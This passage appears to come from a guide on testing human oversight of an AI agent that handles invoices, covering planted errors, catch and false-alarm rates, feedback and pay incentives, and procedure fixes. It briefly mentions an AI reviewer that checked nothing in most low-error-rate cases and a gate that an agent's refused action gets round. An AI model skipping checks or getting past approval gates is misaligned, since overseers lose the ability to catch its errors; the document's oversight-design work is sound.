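People behave differently when they know they are being watched. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them, and the professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated. Telling staff nothing would be unfair, and they would be angry when they found out. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the company plants errors, but not when or what kind. The planted errors must be hard to tell from real ones. If every fake invoice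 comes from an unfamiliar supplier on a Monday morning, clerks will soon recognise the tests by those signs without having to find the error.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of one airport's projected images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also learn to recognize repeated images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the average score still rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned the images. A deployer can reduce both problems by copying errors that its agent has made and using each one only once.

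Testers who plant errors can easily forget to include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems, which together caught 93. In all seven missed cases, something had been deleted from a paper. People may not share this weakness, but operators also tend to miss what a system fails to mention. A test for the clerk should therefore include an invoice that the agent should have flagged but didn't.

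Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily. The agent gets about six of its 600 monthly invoices wrong. If the director adds 20 wrong ones, the share of errors rises from about 1% to more than 4%, and the clerk may catch more of them than in an ordinary month. How much an AI reviewer checks can also depend on the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was told how common errors were and looked for wrong figures in drafts about company accounts. It checked more as the stated rate rose, and when the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three of four cases.

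The frequency of errors should mainly affect the clerk's criterion, as in the picture searches for rare targets, so a test with many errors can measure *d′* fairly well but overstate the catch rate. Suppose clerk A's criterion rises by half a unit when errors become rare again. The catch rate falls from 80% to about 63% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 2%, although the clerk's ability is the same. Adding only two errors a month would keep conditions close to normal, but collecting 20 would take ten months. The overstatement is less of a concern for a deployer that seeds errors permanently, because its clerks always work under the test conditions.

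Feedback can make people less vigilant. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. A clerk who reports a suspicious invoice and learns that it isn't a test may likewise relax when the suspicion matters most. The ledger should hold every reported invoice until someone has investigated it, and only then show whether the director planted it.

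Blaming people for poor test scores does the most lasting damage. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A clerk who loses a bonus for each missed error, but nothing for a false alarm, will learn to refuse anything unusual, which produces a high catch rate but delays payments to honest suppliers. Counting false alarms exposes this problem, but it is better not to tie pay to scores at all, particularly since each clerk sees too few planted errors for a fair comparison.

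AESIA's advice to keep planted errors out of live use is sensible for insulin doses, but payments allow other safeguards. The director could put one of the wholesaler's own account numbers on the fake invoices, have the bank block transfers to that account, and list every planted invoice so that someone can remove them all afterwards.

### Changing the procedure after a test

The director should decide before a test which results would lead to a change, because almost any score can seem acceptable afterwards. The kind of failure then suggests what to change first.

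| Result | Likely problem | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Several people get the same step wrong | The wording or the screen | Rewrite the step or redesign the screen |
| A refused action happens anyway | The gate has a way round it | Remove the agent's permission until the gate works |
| The drill shows slow noticing | Nobody is watching the right thing | Add an automatic alert or limit |
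| Few catches and few false alarms | Clerks approve too readily, or rarely look | Send them fewer requests and allow more time for each |
| Many catches and many false alarms | Clerks are too suspicious | Remove penalties for misses |
| Catches and false alarms are about equally common | Clerks can't tell right from wrong | Give them evidence from outside the agent |

The FDA ranks training and written warnings last among fixes, after design changes and built-in safeguards, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual to hand. If a test reveals a serious error, a manufacturer can't just promise extra training, but has to supply new data showing that the training works. Managers often respond to a bad result with more training, and an office would do well to require the same evidence from them.

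Suppose three of the clerk's four misses were invoices that the company had already paid. The procedure tells the clerk to search the bank's records for each invoice number, but the agent had read "4471" as "4471-A" on the second copy, so the search found nothing. The director could remind the clerk to search more carefully, then plant another 20 errors over ten more weeks. If the clerk caught 19 of them, the interval would be 76% to 99%. That overlaps with the earlier interval, so the director still couldn't be sure that the reminder had helped.

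Alternatively, the ledger could put on hold any invoice with the same supplier, amount and order number as one already paid. The director could test this in an afternoon by submitting a dozen duplicates with slightly different invoice numbers and checking that the ledger holds every one. It will also hold a few legitimate invoices, such as equal instalments on one order, which the clerk can release after checking the contract. The director can then use the planted errors for problems the ledger can't detect, such as a forged account number on an otherwise correct invoice.
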